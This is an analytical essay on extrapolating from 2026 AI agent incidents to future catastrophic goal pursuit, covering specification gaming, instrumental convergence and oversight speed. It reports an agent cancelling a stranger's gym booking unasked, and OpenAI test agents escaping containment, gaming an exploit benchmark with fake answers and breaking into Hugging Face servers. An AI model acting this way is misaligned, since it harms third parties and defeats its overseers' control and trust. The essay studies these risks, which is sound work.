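# Extrapolating from today's AI agents to fast, unforeseen goal pursuit by future ones

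## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes many steps with tools, such as running code or using websites, to complete a task. Users and developers have seen agents complete tasks by methods that nobody intended, which in 2026 included breaking into other people's computer systems. Some researchers and commentators argue from these episodes that more capable agents, working faster than people can follow, may also reach their goals by unintended methods, with catastrophic results. This argument is an extrapolation, which means an inference from systems that people have observed to systems outside the observed range.

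A minor incident in Melbourne, made public in August 2026, has most of the elements of the argument. That April, Andrew Bird, who works on AI at a software company, wanted a place in a pilates class that was often overbooked. He gave the task to OpenClaw, a program that lets people direct an AI model through chat messages, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a BBC report reprinted by SigmaLive, the agent got around the gym's limit on how far ahead customers could book. Bird was also fourth on the waitlist for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him up. It replied that, as a test, it had cancelled the booking of the person in first place, and that Bird was now third. He asked it to undo the cancellation, but it could not.

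Bird had asked whether moving up the waitlist was possible but, as Fox News pointed out, had not told the agent to remove anybody. The security researcher Florian Roth thought this excused Bird too easily, since the gym offered no legitimate way to jump the queue and Bird had asked for one anyway. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reported Roth's objection and answered it by placing the cancellation before Bird's question. Other accounts put it after, and the agent's message fits either order. The order matters a little, because if the cancellation came first, the agent was experimenting with a stranger's booking before anyone had asked about moving up, rather than overreaching while serving a request. Most of the story rests on Bird's own account, and he has since deleted his blog post about it.

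In this debate, a *goal* is the outcome that an agent's behaviour is organised around, whether somebody stated it in the task or the agent acquired it in training. Here the goal was a better place in the queue. The *overseers* are the people, and their automated monitors, who are supposed to notice and stop what an agent should not do. Bird was the only overseer here, and he learned of the cancellation from the agent. Removing a stranger from the queue was an *unforeseen means*, a way of reaching the goal that Bird had neither approved nor thought to forbid.

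The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, used the case as a warning to the public. ASD (2026) classed it as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. A closely related term is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task's measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave an early example, a machine that learns strategy from war games and whose policy "would win a nominal victory on points" while the country it serves is destroyed. Bird's case is slightly different because the agent used the wrong method to improve on a sound measure, since third place really is better than fourth.

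*Capability* is what an agent can do when it tries, and *propensity* is how often it does a given thing in a given kind of situation. Bird's agent removed a stranger without asking, but it then drafted an email to report the security flaw and waited for Bird's approval before sending it, a detail most retellings omit. The agent could have acted without permission all evening but did so only some of the time, which doesn't fit well with the BBC's remark that agents "will go to any lengths" to finish a job.

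### Six premises

Written out in full, the argument has six premises and a conclusion.

1. More capable agents find more unforeseen means to a given goal.
2. They use some of those means, including ones their overseers would have forbidden.
3. They act faster than overseers can respond.
4. Capability will keep growing.
5. Behaviour seen in today's agents carries over to later ones.
6. The resulting actions can be large enough, and hard enough to reverse, to be catastrophic.

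Therefore future agents, pursuing quite ordinary goals, may cause a catastrophe by means nobody foresaw and before anybody stops them.

Premises 1 and 4 concern capability, which people can test by giving agents harder problems and by tracking measures such as the length of task that agents complete. Premises 2 and 5 concern propensity, and a more capable agent could in principle have less of it, just as a skilled locksmith may know many ways into a house without ever burgling one. Premise 6 depends on conditions in the world, including what agents have access to, how well other people have secured their systems, and whether anyone can repair the damage. Premise 3 combines the agent's speed with *response time*, the interval from the first unwanted action until overseers have noticed it, decided what to do and stopped it. Bird, for example, reacted as soon as he heard, but the booking was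 already gone.

The conclusion needs all six premises, so doubt about any one of them is also doubt about the conclusion. If someone gives each premise a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six hold is 0.9^6, or about 53%. At 70% each, it falls to about 12%. The assumption matters because the premises support each other. For example, if capability grows enormously, agents are also more likely to outrun their overseers. The six premises also describe only one route to disaster, and an agent that did its damage slowly and unnoticed would not need premise 3. The conclusion is only that catastrophe "may" happen, and most people would find even a 12% chance of that worrying.

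Popular versions of the argument tend to skip steps. An expert in PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* said that agents are "increasingly capable of pursuing those objectives, which causes increasing levels of harm". This goes from capability to harm without addressing whether agents use what they find or whether anyone stops them in time. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* discussed Bird's waitlist alongside a far more serious event, the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's test agents into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. It attributed both to the same "programmed instinct" at different levels of sophistication. That may be right, but the claim that two systems of very different strength share a tendency is a small-scale version of premise 5, and discussing the two events together does not establish it.

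### Why extrapolation is harder than generalisation

A researcher can estimate how often copies of Bird's agent would remove a stranger by running a similar errand on a similarly insecure booking system a few hundred times and counting the removals. More runs shrink the margin of error. Bird's story alone shows that such a removal can happen, but not how often, because nobody reports the bookings that go right.

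Researchers cannot run trials on a more capable agent that does not exist yet. More trials of today's agents give a more precise estimate of how those agents behave, but the results apply to later agents only under an added assumption about how behaviour changes as capability grows.

An invented example shows how much the forecast depends on that assumption. Suppose three successive generations of agents use forbidden means in 2%, 4% and 8% of test runs. One analyst sees a rate that doubles each time and expects 64% in the sixth generation. Another sees increases that grow by two percentage points each time (first 2, then 4, so next 6) and expects 32%. Both curves fit all three observations exactly. The doubling has to slow by the seventh generation, when the rate would otherwise exceed 100%, but the three observations don't show when. A third analyst expects the developers to notice the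 8%, change the training and bring the rate down to 1%. Measuring the first three rates more precisely would not settle which analyst is right.

Knowing what causes a behaviour can help in extrapolating it. Engineers can design bridges longer than any in existence because the same mechanics governs long and short bridges, and they know where it stops being a good approximation. For agents, the equivalent would be an account of why they take forbidden routes. If the cause is that training rewards results and takes little account of methods, the behaviour should last as long as that kind of training does. If the cause is a gap in the agent's understanding of what people find acceptable, a more capable agent might well behave better. Both explanations fit Bird's case about equally well, but they lead to opposite predictions about more capable agents.

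Capability is also rarely the only thing that changes. Later agents will have different training and permissions, and they will work in settings unlike the tests. An estimate that extrapolates across several of these differences at once is weaker than one that extrapolates across a single difference.

### From Wiener to Bostrom

In an article adapted from a December 1959 lecture, Wiener argued against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that scored possible moves by giving numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stopped playing and used the record of past games to work out which weights went best with winning. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it, and its tactics "may be quite unforeseen".

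Wiener then turned from originality to speed. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but they may understand it only after it has finished. An off switch isn't enough either, since somebody has to know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals about his body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. The factory is a fair illustration of premise 3 even though it has no intelligence.

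Wiener assumed less about future machines than his reputation suggests. He saw no specific limit to the levels of strategy that learning machines might reach, though he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. Friends of his predicted master-level chess programs within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make such a prediction. He did think people were likely to use learning machines to program a push-button war, which led him to the problem of extrapolation. Such a machine could not learn from real push-button wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to train on games and then act in a real war. He noted that even a chess player who studies old games must judge how much of the record is still relevant, since chess theory changes.

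Wiener also warned that "we cannot transfer to these new devices the assumptions" of a generation earlier. He was addressing people who thought machines were harmless, but the warning applies just as well to anyone who assumes an agent from 2036 will have the habits of one from 2026.

Two later writers argued from theory. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and preserve their goals, unless designers took explicit steps to prevent this. He gave the example of a robot built only to play chess, which would resist being switched off because it could not win games while off. Omohundro assumed a system that behaves roughly like the rational agent of economics, with consistent preferences and the ability to improve itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom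 developed the point about *instrumental goals*, which are things useful for many different ends, such as access, information or computing power. He considered a machine that far exceeds people in practically every field, possibly after a very rapid rise, and pursues a lasting final goal.

Omohundro and Bostrom had hardly any record of incidents to extrapolate from, so they reasoned from what a capable pursuer of goals would do. The 2026 argument starts instead from what agents have done. The two approaches can support each other, but they conflict if what Bostrom called a "treacherous turn" is possible. He warned that a machine might cooperate while it is weak, because cooperating serves its goals, and stop once it is strong. Present behaviour would then be a poor guide to later behaviour, which casts doubt on premise 5. Someone who accepts today's bad behaviour as evidence about the future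 but dismisses today's good behaviour needs to justify the difference. One possible justification is that a single break-in shows a tendency exists, while a clean record is compatible with both safety and concealment. This justification is limited, because developers can often train a tendency away once they have seen it.

None of these writers' arguments requires the machine to be malicious. Wiener illustrated his with tales in which magic carries out orders literally, such as the one about an enchanted broom that keeps carrying water until its young master nearly drowns. The security writer Bruce Schneier had been using a hypothetical much like the gym booking in talks about "AI genies", and announced in Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) that it had now happened. Bird wrote of his agent, "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful." After the Hugging Face intrusion, headlines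 described an agent gone "rogue", but the computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American that it had not really been running amok.

The argument does not require the agent to be conscious either. An agent has a goal, in the sense used here, if it looks for another route to an outcome when one is blocked. If its actions make someone lose a place in a queue, the effect on that person is the same whether or not the agent is conscious.

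### Where people disagree

Some prominent people accept some of the six premises and reject others. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to break down the arguments about AI made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, and sorted their premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two camps disagreed mainly about forecasts and causal claims, and rarely about current facts. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the pattern fits the six premises well, since hardly anyone disputes that the incidents of 2026 took place.

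One of their comparisons is between the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks lasting control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the present state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures (premises 4 and 6). LeCun also expects countermeasures to keep pace, such as personal AI assistants that screen out manipulation by other AI systems. Applied to oversight in general, his argument would be that overseers will have fast machines too, which is an objection to premise 3.

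Koçak and colleagues also found that 76% of all the conclusions in their material, across all topics, relied on at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated. In the argument about agents, the unstated premise is most likely premise 5. People who tell the story of the gym and then speak of superintelligence have usually assumed it without saying so. Critics can also make the opposite assumption without stating it, namely that developers will have fixed today's faults before agents become powerful enough for the faults to matter.

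## Why more capable agents find means nobody listed

Premise 1, that more capable agents find more unforeseen means to a given goal, is a claim about search. Suppose a company gives an agent the job of reducing the number of unanswered customer complaints. The agent thinks of various plans, estimates what each would do to the number, and carries out the one that looks best:

chosen plan = argmax U(x), for x in M

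Here M is the set of plans the agent can find, U(x) is the score it expects plan x to get, and "argmax" means the plan with the highest score. Real agents rarely compare all their plans at once. They usually try one, look at the result and try another. The formula still roughly describes them if they keep replacing plans with higher-scoring ones.

Let N be the set of plans that the company's managers thought of before they handed over the job. If the agent can find everything in N and some further plans besides, then

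highest U in M ≥ highest U in N

because adding plans to a set cannot lower its maximum. Whenever the left side is strictly larger, the agent's choice is a plan that no manager considered. The managers may have had in mind quicker replies and a few more staff. The agent may also discover that it can mark complaints as answered without answering them, or move the complaints form to a page nobody visits. Either would bring the number close to zero, and more cheaply than anything in N.

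A rough calculation shows that the more plans an agent can find, the more likely its top plan is one nobody listed. Suppose the managers thought of n of the m plans the agent can find, and that a plan's score is unrelated to whether they thought of it. The chance that they missed the top plan is then 1 − n/m. If they thought of 20 plans, that chance is 80% for an agent that finds 100 plans and 98% for one that finds 1,000. In practice, people tend to think of good plans early, so the true figures would be lower. A missed plan can also be useful, such as a new proof of an old theorem, and finding such plans is much of the reason people want capable agents.

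### The plan that nobody considered

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called the case in which the missed plan is bad an *unforeseen maximum*. The entry of that name on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, adds a quantity V for what the programmer actually cares about. The programmer finds the plan in N that scores highest on U, judges that it would also do well on V, and concludes that a machine built to maximise U will be beneficial. But the machine searches M, which contains another plan with a higher U and a much lower V.

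At a 2009 conference, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise the gain in how well it can compress its sensory data. He expected this goal to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the machine could do better by building devices that encrypt long, regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. The data would look random until the key was revealed, and could then be compressed to almost nothing. The machine could also have pursued science and art, but those would have produced smaller gains in compression.

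Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* gives reasons why a clever person overlooks such a plan. People search for plans that they would like and that look normal, so the strange one never occurs to them. They also confuse the helpful with the optimal. Once they see that science would raise the score, they stop looking, although the prediction holds only if nothing else would raise it more. Knowing about the second mistake helps a little, because a programmer can make a habit of asking what else would raise the score, but the answers will still be limited to plans he can think of.

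Testing may not reveal the plan either. If the complaints agent had no control over the website during development, it could not have hidden the form, no matter how many times the managers tested the agent. The bad plan enters M only when the agent gains the access or the skill to carry it out.

### Forbidding plans one at a time

Forbidding a bad plan once somebody has seen it may lead an AI to a similar plan that isn't forbidden. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an imaginary AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power it begins to consider giving people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI gives heroin to humans. The AI then makes about the smallest change that escapes each new penalty. It moves on to cocaine. After the programmers ban all listed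 drugs, it plans research into an unlisted one, then a separate machine to administer heroin, then payments to people who will do it, and then an advertising campaign.

In the formula, the programmers have removed one plan from M, and the agent takes the best one left. Plans that closely resemble the banned one tend to score nearly as well, for the same reasons.

This pattern arises only if the agent chooses plans by their results, so that a substitute with the same results is just as good. The domain must also have too many options for anyone to list the substitutes. A programmer who forbids the centre square in tic-tac-toe can check every other square for a strategic equivalent, but nobody can check every chemical, or everything an agent might do on a computer network. Finally, the programmers must be unable to state exactly what they value. Chess also has too many options to list, but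 programmers can define winning exactly, so nobody needs to patch a chess program's goal.

Arbital also gives the example of people and companies, who often respond to a ban on a profitable practice by switching to a similar one that barely complies. This is common in tax law. The parallel is weaker than it looks, though, because most people don't respond to the law against burglary by looking for the nearest legal equivalent.

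A commenter there, whom the author addressed as Paul, doubted that anyone reasonable would build a system that maximises one thing minus a list of ad hoc penalties, because such a design looked bound to fail. He also thought that sophisticated AI systems might not pursue explicitly written goals at all. The author bet that the alternatives would also search for a maximum. Paul was largely right about design, since developers of today's agents do not write a utility function by hand. But when they tighten permissions and instructions after an incident, they are adding patches.

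### Expecting the win without predicting the moves

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, gives a reason why overseers can't predict and forbid all of a sufficiently capable agent's bad plans beforehand. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. So a weaker player can't predict all of a stronger player's moves, except in games simple enough for perfect play, though the weaker player can still confidently expect to lose.

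Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imaginary program that picks each move at random using the probabilities an observer assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer therefore has the same expectations about each program's next move, but expects their games to end very differently. An unlikely move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the program has probably found an advantage the observer missed. An overseer who sees a strong agent do something odd should likewise suspect that it has found something that works.

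Vinge's principle is a strong objection to relying on lists drawn up in advance, but a much weaker one to reviewing each action before it takes effect, if there is time to review it. Predicting a plan is harder than judging one that has been proposed. A manager who would never have thought of hiding the complaints form can tell at once, on seeing the plan, that it is unacceptable. Predicting the outcome is also harder for an agent than it was for Deep Blue, which people expected to win because they knew that it played to win. Nobody knows an agent's goal as surely as that. A commenter on Arbital pointed out that a person could in principle work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand, so part of the program's advantage is speed.

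### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 routes to a goal that the overseers would object to, and they have blocked 40 of them. The agent finds each of the remaining 960 with probability p and, if it finds one, uses it with probability q. Here p stands for capability and q for propensity. The agent leaves any given route alone with probability 1 − pq. If the routes are independent, the chance that it uses at least one is

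1 − (1 − pq)^960

| Chance of finding each route (p) | Chance of using a route once found (q) | Chance of at least one use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 62% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 9% |

If the agent uses every route it finds, a tenfold rise in p raises the chance of at least one use from 9% to 62%, and another tenfold rise makes it practically certain. But if an agent with p = 0.01 uses only one in a hundred of the routes it finds (q = 0.01), the chance is 9% again. A better disposition can offset greater capability because the chance depends on the product pq, but the disposition has to keep improving as capability grows. An agent that found every route would have to pass up 9,999 out of 10,000 to stay at 9%. The chance also rises with the amount of work, since ten separate tasks with a 9% chance each give 62% overall.

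The numbers are invented, and independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong, since many routes may depend on the same skill or weakness. In an extreme case, the agent has a 0.1% chance of acquiring a skill that opens all 960 routes, and otherwise finds none. With q = 1, the chance that it uses at least one route is then 0.1% instead of 62%, although the expected number of uses is 0.96 either way. The agent's decisions about whether to use the routes it finds may also be linked. Suppose it finds all 960 and has a 1% chance of using each. It is almost certain to use at least one if it decides separately each time, but the chance is 1% if it decides once whether to go around restrictions at all.

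The model leaves out other things too. An agent whose approved plan works may never look for another, and overseers can block more routes after the first misuse. Training that changes p will often change q too, in either direction. The model also ignores differences in severity, counting a queue-jump and a disaster as one use each.

### Measures that leave something out

The search model shows that the best-scoring plan may be bad, but not how bad. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this question for measures that omit something people value. It describes the world as a set of attributes that a person cares about, and gives a robot a measure of success that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The paper proves that if the robot's optimisation settles into a final state,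 every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its measure includes.

Their example is a platform that recommends content and has four attributes, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers measure only revenue and quality. Suppose that nothing can fall below zero and that the platform starts with 1 each for revenue and quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As the robot raises revenue and quality in equal steps, taking equally from the other two, the total climbs to 20, the highest possible, when all four stand at 5. But revenue and quality can still rise, so the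 robot continues until they are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, for a total of about 14.1. Anyone who checked the results only while the total was rising would have concluded that the measure was sound.

The final loss is modest here because the omitted attributes stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns losses of any size and needs stronger assumptions. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to produce such a loss. Pushing the world too far in any direction must also make it either impossible or undesirable, so that no gain in revenue could compensate for an endless decline in well-being. And the robot must pursue a measure on which more is always better. This last assumption fits a company's profits better than the complaints agent, which has nothing left to gain once the number of complaints is zero.

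They also examined two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was. Any gain on the right measure is then a real gain, but the robot has to protect a large set of things that nobody has listed. The second is for people to keep revising the measure to include whatever matters most at the moment. In the model, this guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The second remedy therefore depends on premise 3 being false.

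The robot in this model pursues exactly the measure that people gave it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argued that a trained system's behaviour always departs somewhat from the objective it was trained on, because the network cannot represent the ideal solution exactly, it learns from a limited sample of situations, and training stops before finding the best available settings. The paper concluded that developers need to limit how hard they optimise general-purpose systems, because nobody can tell in advance where a measure will stop tracking what people want. The gap between objective and behaviour is real, but not knowing where the measure will fail is not evidence that this point is close.

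### Instrumental goals in ordinary tasks

Instrumental goals can arise from ordinary tasks. The complaints agent will probably do better with access to the customer database, permission to send email and more computing time, and, like Omohundro's chess robot, it can achieve nothing while it is off. It can pursue these things without any desire for power. They turn up in a search because they make other high-scoring plans possible. Maier and colleagues explain instrumental goals in much the same way.

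*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) combined the idea of instrumental goals with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both ideas are right, people can predict some of what a very capable machine would do without knowing its final goal. *Superintelligence* extended the point to goals that look modest. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group guide to one of the book's chapters, gives the example of an agent that wants to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it can always spend more resources on becoming surer that there really are ten. The example works only if the agent values every gain in certainty, however small, and has no other use for the resources.

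Some philosophers dispute that an agent is likely to pursue something just because it would be useful. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, wrote that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is not likely to try to become one, because he values the time more and might fail anyway. An agent whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk. He then modelled a superintelligence with randomly selected desires and asked which choices would be rational for it. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later, but no such bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources in general. A bias here means only that the agent picks an option more often than it would at random, which can still be less than half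 the time. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't even require an agent to preserve its goals.

Alexander Turner and colleagues have tried to derive power-seeking from mathematics. In 2021 they proved that, in a certain class of models, options that keep more possibilities open tend to be optimal for most ways of assigning rewards. In a simplified case, an agent chooses between shutting down, which has one outcome, and entering a room from which it can reach three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will enter the room with probability 3/4.

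*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) showed how much depends on how states are counted. It replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large collection of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states in the simplified case, the agent goes there with probability 97/100. Either harmless confinement is an easy cure for power-seeking, or a sensible agent would see that the 97 states are much the same, in which case we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

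In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defended part of the idea against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He defined power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for them, that an agent can bring about. An agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose a position with more power, at least when one position clearly offers more than the other, but often neither does. An agent that is happy with almost anything wants protection against a few terrible outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of a few excellent ones, so no ranking of positions by power suits both. The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. It may not be very informative in a world of many strong competitors, where an agent must give up a lot to seize power.

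Thorstad distinguished the claim that many agents will pursue power from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. For example, money would be useful to him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne made a similar point about nation-states, which can seek power without destroying every competitor. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that arguments for convergence tend to assume a single overriding goal, which evolved agents do not have. In replying to Gallow, *The Veto Variable* (2026) concedes that if we know the direction of an influence but not its size, we can identify an incentive but cannot make a prediction.

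These objections weaken the case for a machine that seeks control of everything, but premise 1 requires only a weaker claim. Gallow and Tarsney asked what an agent would do if people knew almost nothing about its goals. But people know a lot about the tasks they give to agents, and access to accounts, data and computing power helps with a large share of those tasks. An agent that looks for a password to finish a report has an instrumental goal, whether or not a superintelligence with random desires would want to survive.

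### Understanding what people meant

In the imaginary case, the complaints agent hid the form because doing so scored well. A more capable agent would surely understand that its employers didn't want this. If greater capability also brings a better grasp of people's intentions, agents might use fewer unforeseen means even as they become able to find more of them.

Thorstad develops this objection by arguing that many classic examples of misdirected goals come from very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. A language model trained on text about nearly everything people do is unlikely to make that mistake. He told GPT-4o, which he considers far from the best model, to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours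 to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood the instruction as people would mean it, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a long task, when a forbidden method works and the approved ones have failed.

Bostrom anticipated the objection in *Superintelligence*, where he used the term "perverse instantiation" for a machine satisfying the goal people gave it in a way that defeats their purpose. For example, a machine asked to make people smile might work directly on their facial muscles. *Superintelligence 12* summarises his reply, which was that the machine may well know what its programmers meant, but its goal is to make people smile, not to do what they meant.

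Bostrom's reply separates understanding an intention from acting on it, and the distinction is sound. Many people know exactly what a tax law is for and still arrange their finances to get around it. But the reply fits best if the machine's goal is already fixed when it learns to understand people. Today's language models learn a great deal about human intentions from text before developers train them to complete tasks. An instruction in ordinary English can then point the agent towards what the user meant, which a numerical score for smiles cannot do.

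Whether the agent follows that intention depends on its later training. If developers reward it for completing tasks and cannot tell an honest solution from a well-disguised shortcut, both earn the same reward, and the shortcut may take less effort. An agent with better understanding would still have that incentive and could be better at disguising the shortcut. Measured rates of reward hacking, and what agents wrote in their reasoning during the Hugging Face intrusion, are more direct evidence on this than an answer to a hypothetical question.

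In the worked example, suppose an agent has a probability p = 0.001 of finding each of the 960 routes and a probability q = 0.1 of using a route it finds, which gives a 9% chance that it uses at least one. Suppose also that half of its uses happen because it misjudges what people would accept, and half happen even though it knows they would object. If a more capable successor finds routes ten times as often and never misjudges, q falls only to 0.05, and the chance of at least one use rises to 38%. Better judgement would have to cut q by more than a factor of ten to make the successor safer than the original agent, so it would also have to reduce the uses that the agent knows people would object to.

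### Goals with firm prohibitions

An agent can also have prohibitions that no score outweighs. In the formula, the agent then searches only the plans in M that are not in F, the set of forbidden plans. By contrast, an agent would accept the 100-point penalty in Yudkowsky's story for a gain of 101 points. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is somewhere in between, since he admits to sometimes bending his scruples but not to abandoning them for a large gain.

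If F is a list of particular plans, the nearest unblocked strategy remains a problem, however firm the prohibition is. But F can also be a general category, such as using access that nobody granted. A more capable agent would find more plans in that category and be better at recognising that they belong there, so F would grow along with M. This case is close to the agent in the worked example that decides once about all 960 routes, and it is where the objection from better understanding is most convincing. The objection still requires training that makes the prohibition hold even when breaking it would help the agent reach its goal.

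Tarsney accepted that an agent might be strongly averse to seeking power, even where power would serve its other goals. He thought this made little difference to the general argument, because somebody who knows nothing about the agent should consider an attraction to power just as likely. But developers do know something about the agent, since they choose how to train it, and they can try to instil the aversion. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, drew on economics and law to argue for something similar. No employment contract lists everything an employee must not do, and employees fill the gaps with their community's sense of what is wrongful. The paper argues that AI systems will likewise need to count an action's wrongfulness against it. This is weaker than a prohibition, because a large enough reward can still outweigh the wrongfulness.

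An agent also often can't be sure whether an action is forbidden. If a rule permits any step with at most a 1% chance of being a violation, a task with 100 steps could have a 63% chance of at least one violation, assuming the steps are independent. A rule that forbade every doubtful step would leave the agent unable to do much. The agent could ask a person whenever it is unsure, which works as long as there are few enough questions for someone to answer properly.

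On Arbital, Yudkowsky preferred to list the kinds of plan the agent may use and forbid all others. For the complaints agent, this might mean letting it draft replies and suggest changes, with no control over the website or the count. That would rule out both bad plans, including variants the managers had not thought of. It would also rule out good plans outside the approved kinds, so a company that wants an agent for its ingenuity has a reason to keep adding permissions.

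## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, real ones unlike the complaints agent that hides a web form, escaped the systems meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were trying to pass the test. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

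### The test

*ExploitGym* (2026) presents 898 hacking exercises built from real security flaws in ordinary programs, a browser engine and the core of the Linux operating system. Each exercise gives the agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, which proves that it got in. Agents received instructions to use only the specified flaw and a warning that any other approach would fail.

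Some of the exercises have no solution, because not every flaw lets an attacker in and it can be hard to tell which ones do. According to METR, the creators estimated that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. OpenAI found 198 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever answered correctly. Models had sometimes reached an answer through a different flaw, which may explain why OpenAI's figure is lower.

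OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking work in its products, used models less inclined to refuse, and gave some agents far more room for reasoning than any customer gets. The automated monitors that read agents' reasoning in many of OpenAI's other experiments did not cover this one. The main safeguard left was isolation. Each agent worked on its own virtual computer, with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact the others. But all the agents could reach one internal service, from which they installed software.

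About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. The two models are similar in scale. OpenAI's technical report describes the research model as trained for persistence and for working with other agents. As METR understands it, nobody had built the research model to demonstrate bad behaviour.

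### From a note to an intrusion

The events began two months earlier, with tasks unrelated to hacking. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database file it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in the shared service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. By late May, agents had also found a way onto the internet. On 4 July their activity overloaded the service, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The managers handling the outage did not yet understand what the messages meant, and testing resumed on 7 July.

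The next evening, an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task concluded that the task was impossible and left a request for ideas where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent, on discovering the board, wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the investigation, reports that within four hours the agents had a general method for producing the correct answer to any exercise without solving it.

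They then spent several days trying to make such answers look legitimate. On 9 July, a new agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget took over the earlier agent's notes and started assigning work to others. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it, directly or through others. The same day, agents took control of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base with better internet access.

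On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to release private data, and hundreds of other agents left their projects to join in. By the afternoon they were running their own commands on the servers. They went from control of a single process to administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

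OpenAI found that its agents had run commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was published on 16 July, before anyone at the company knew whose agents they were. It reported that the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

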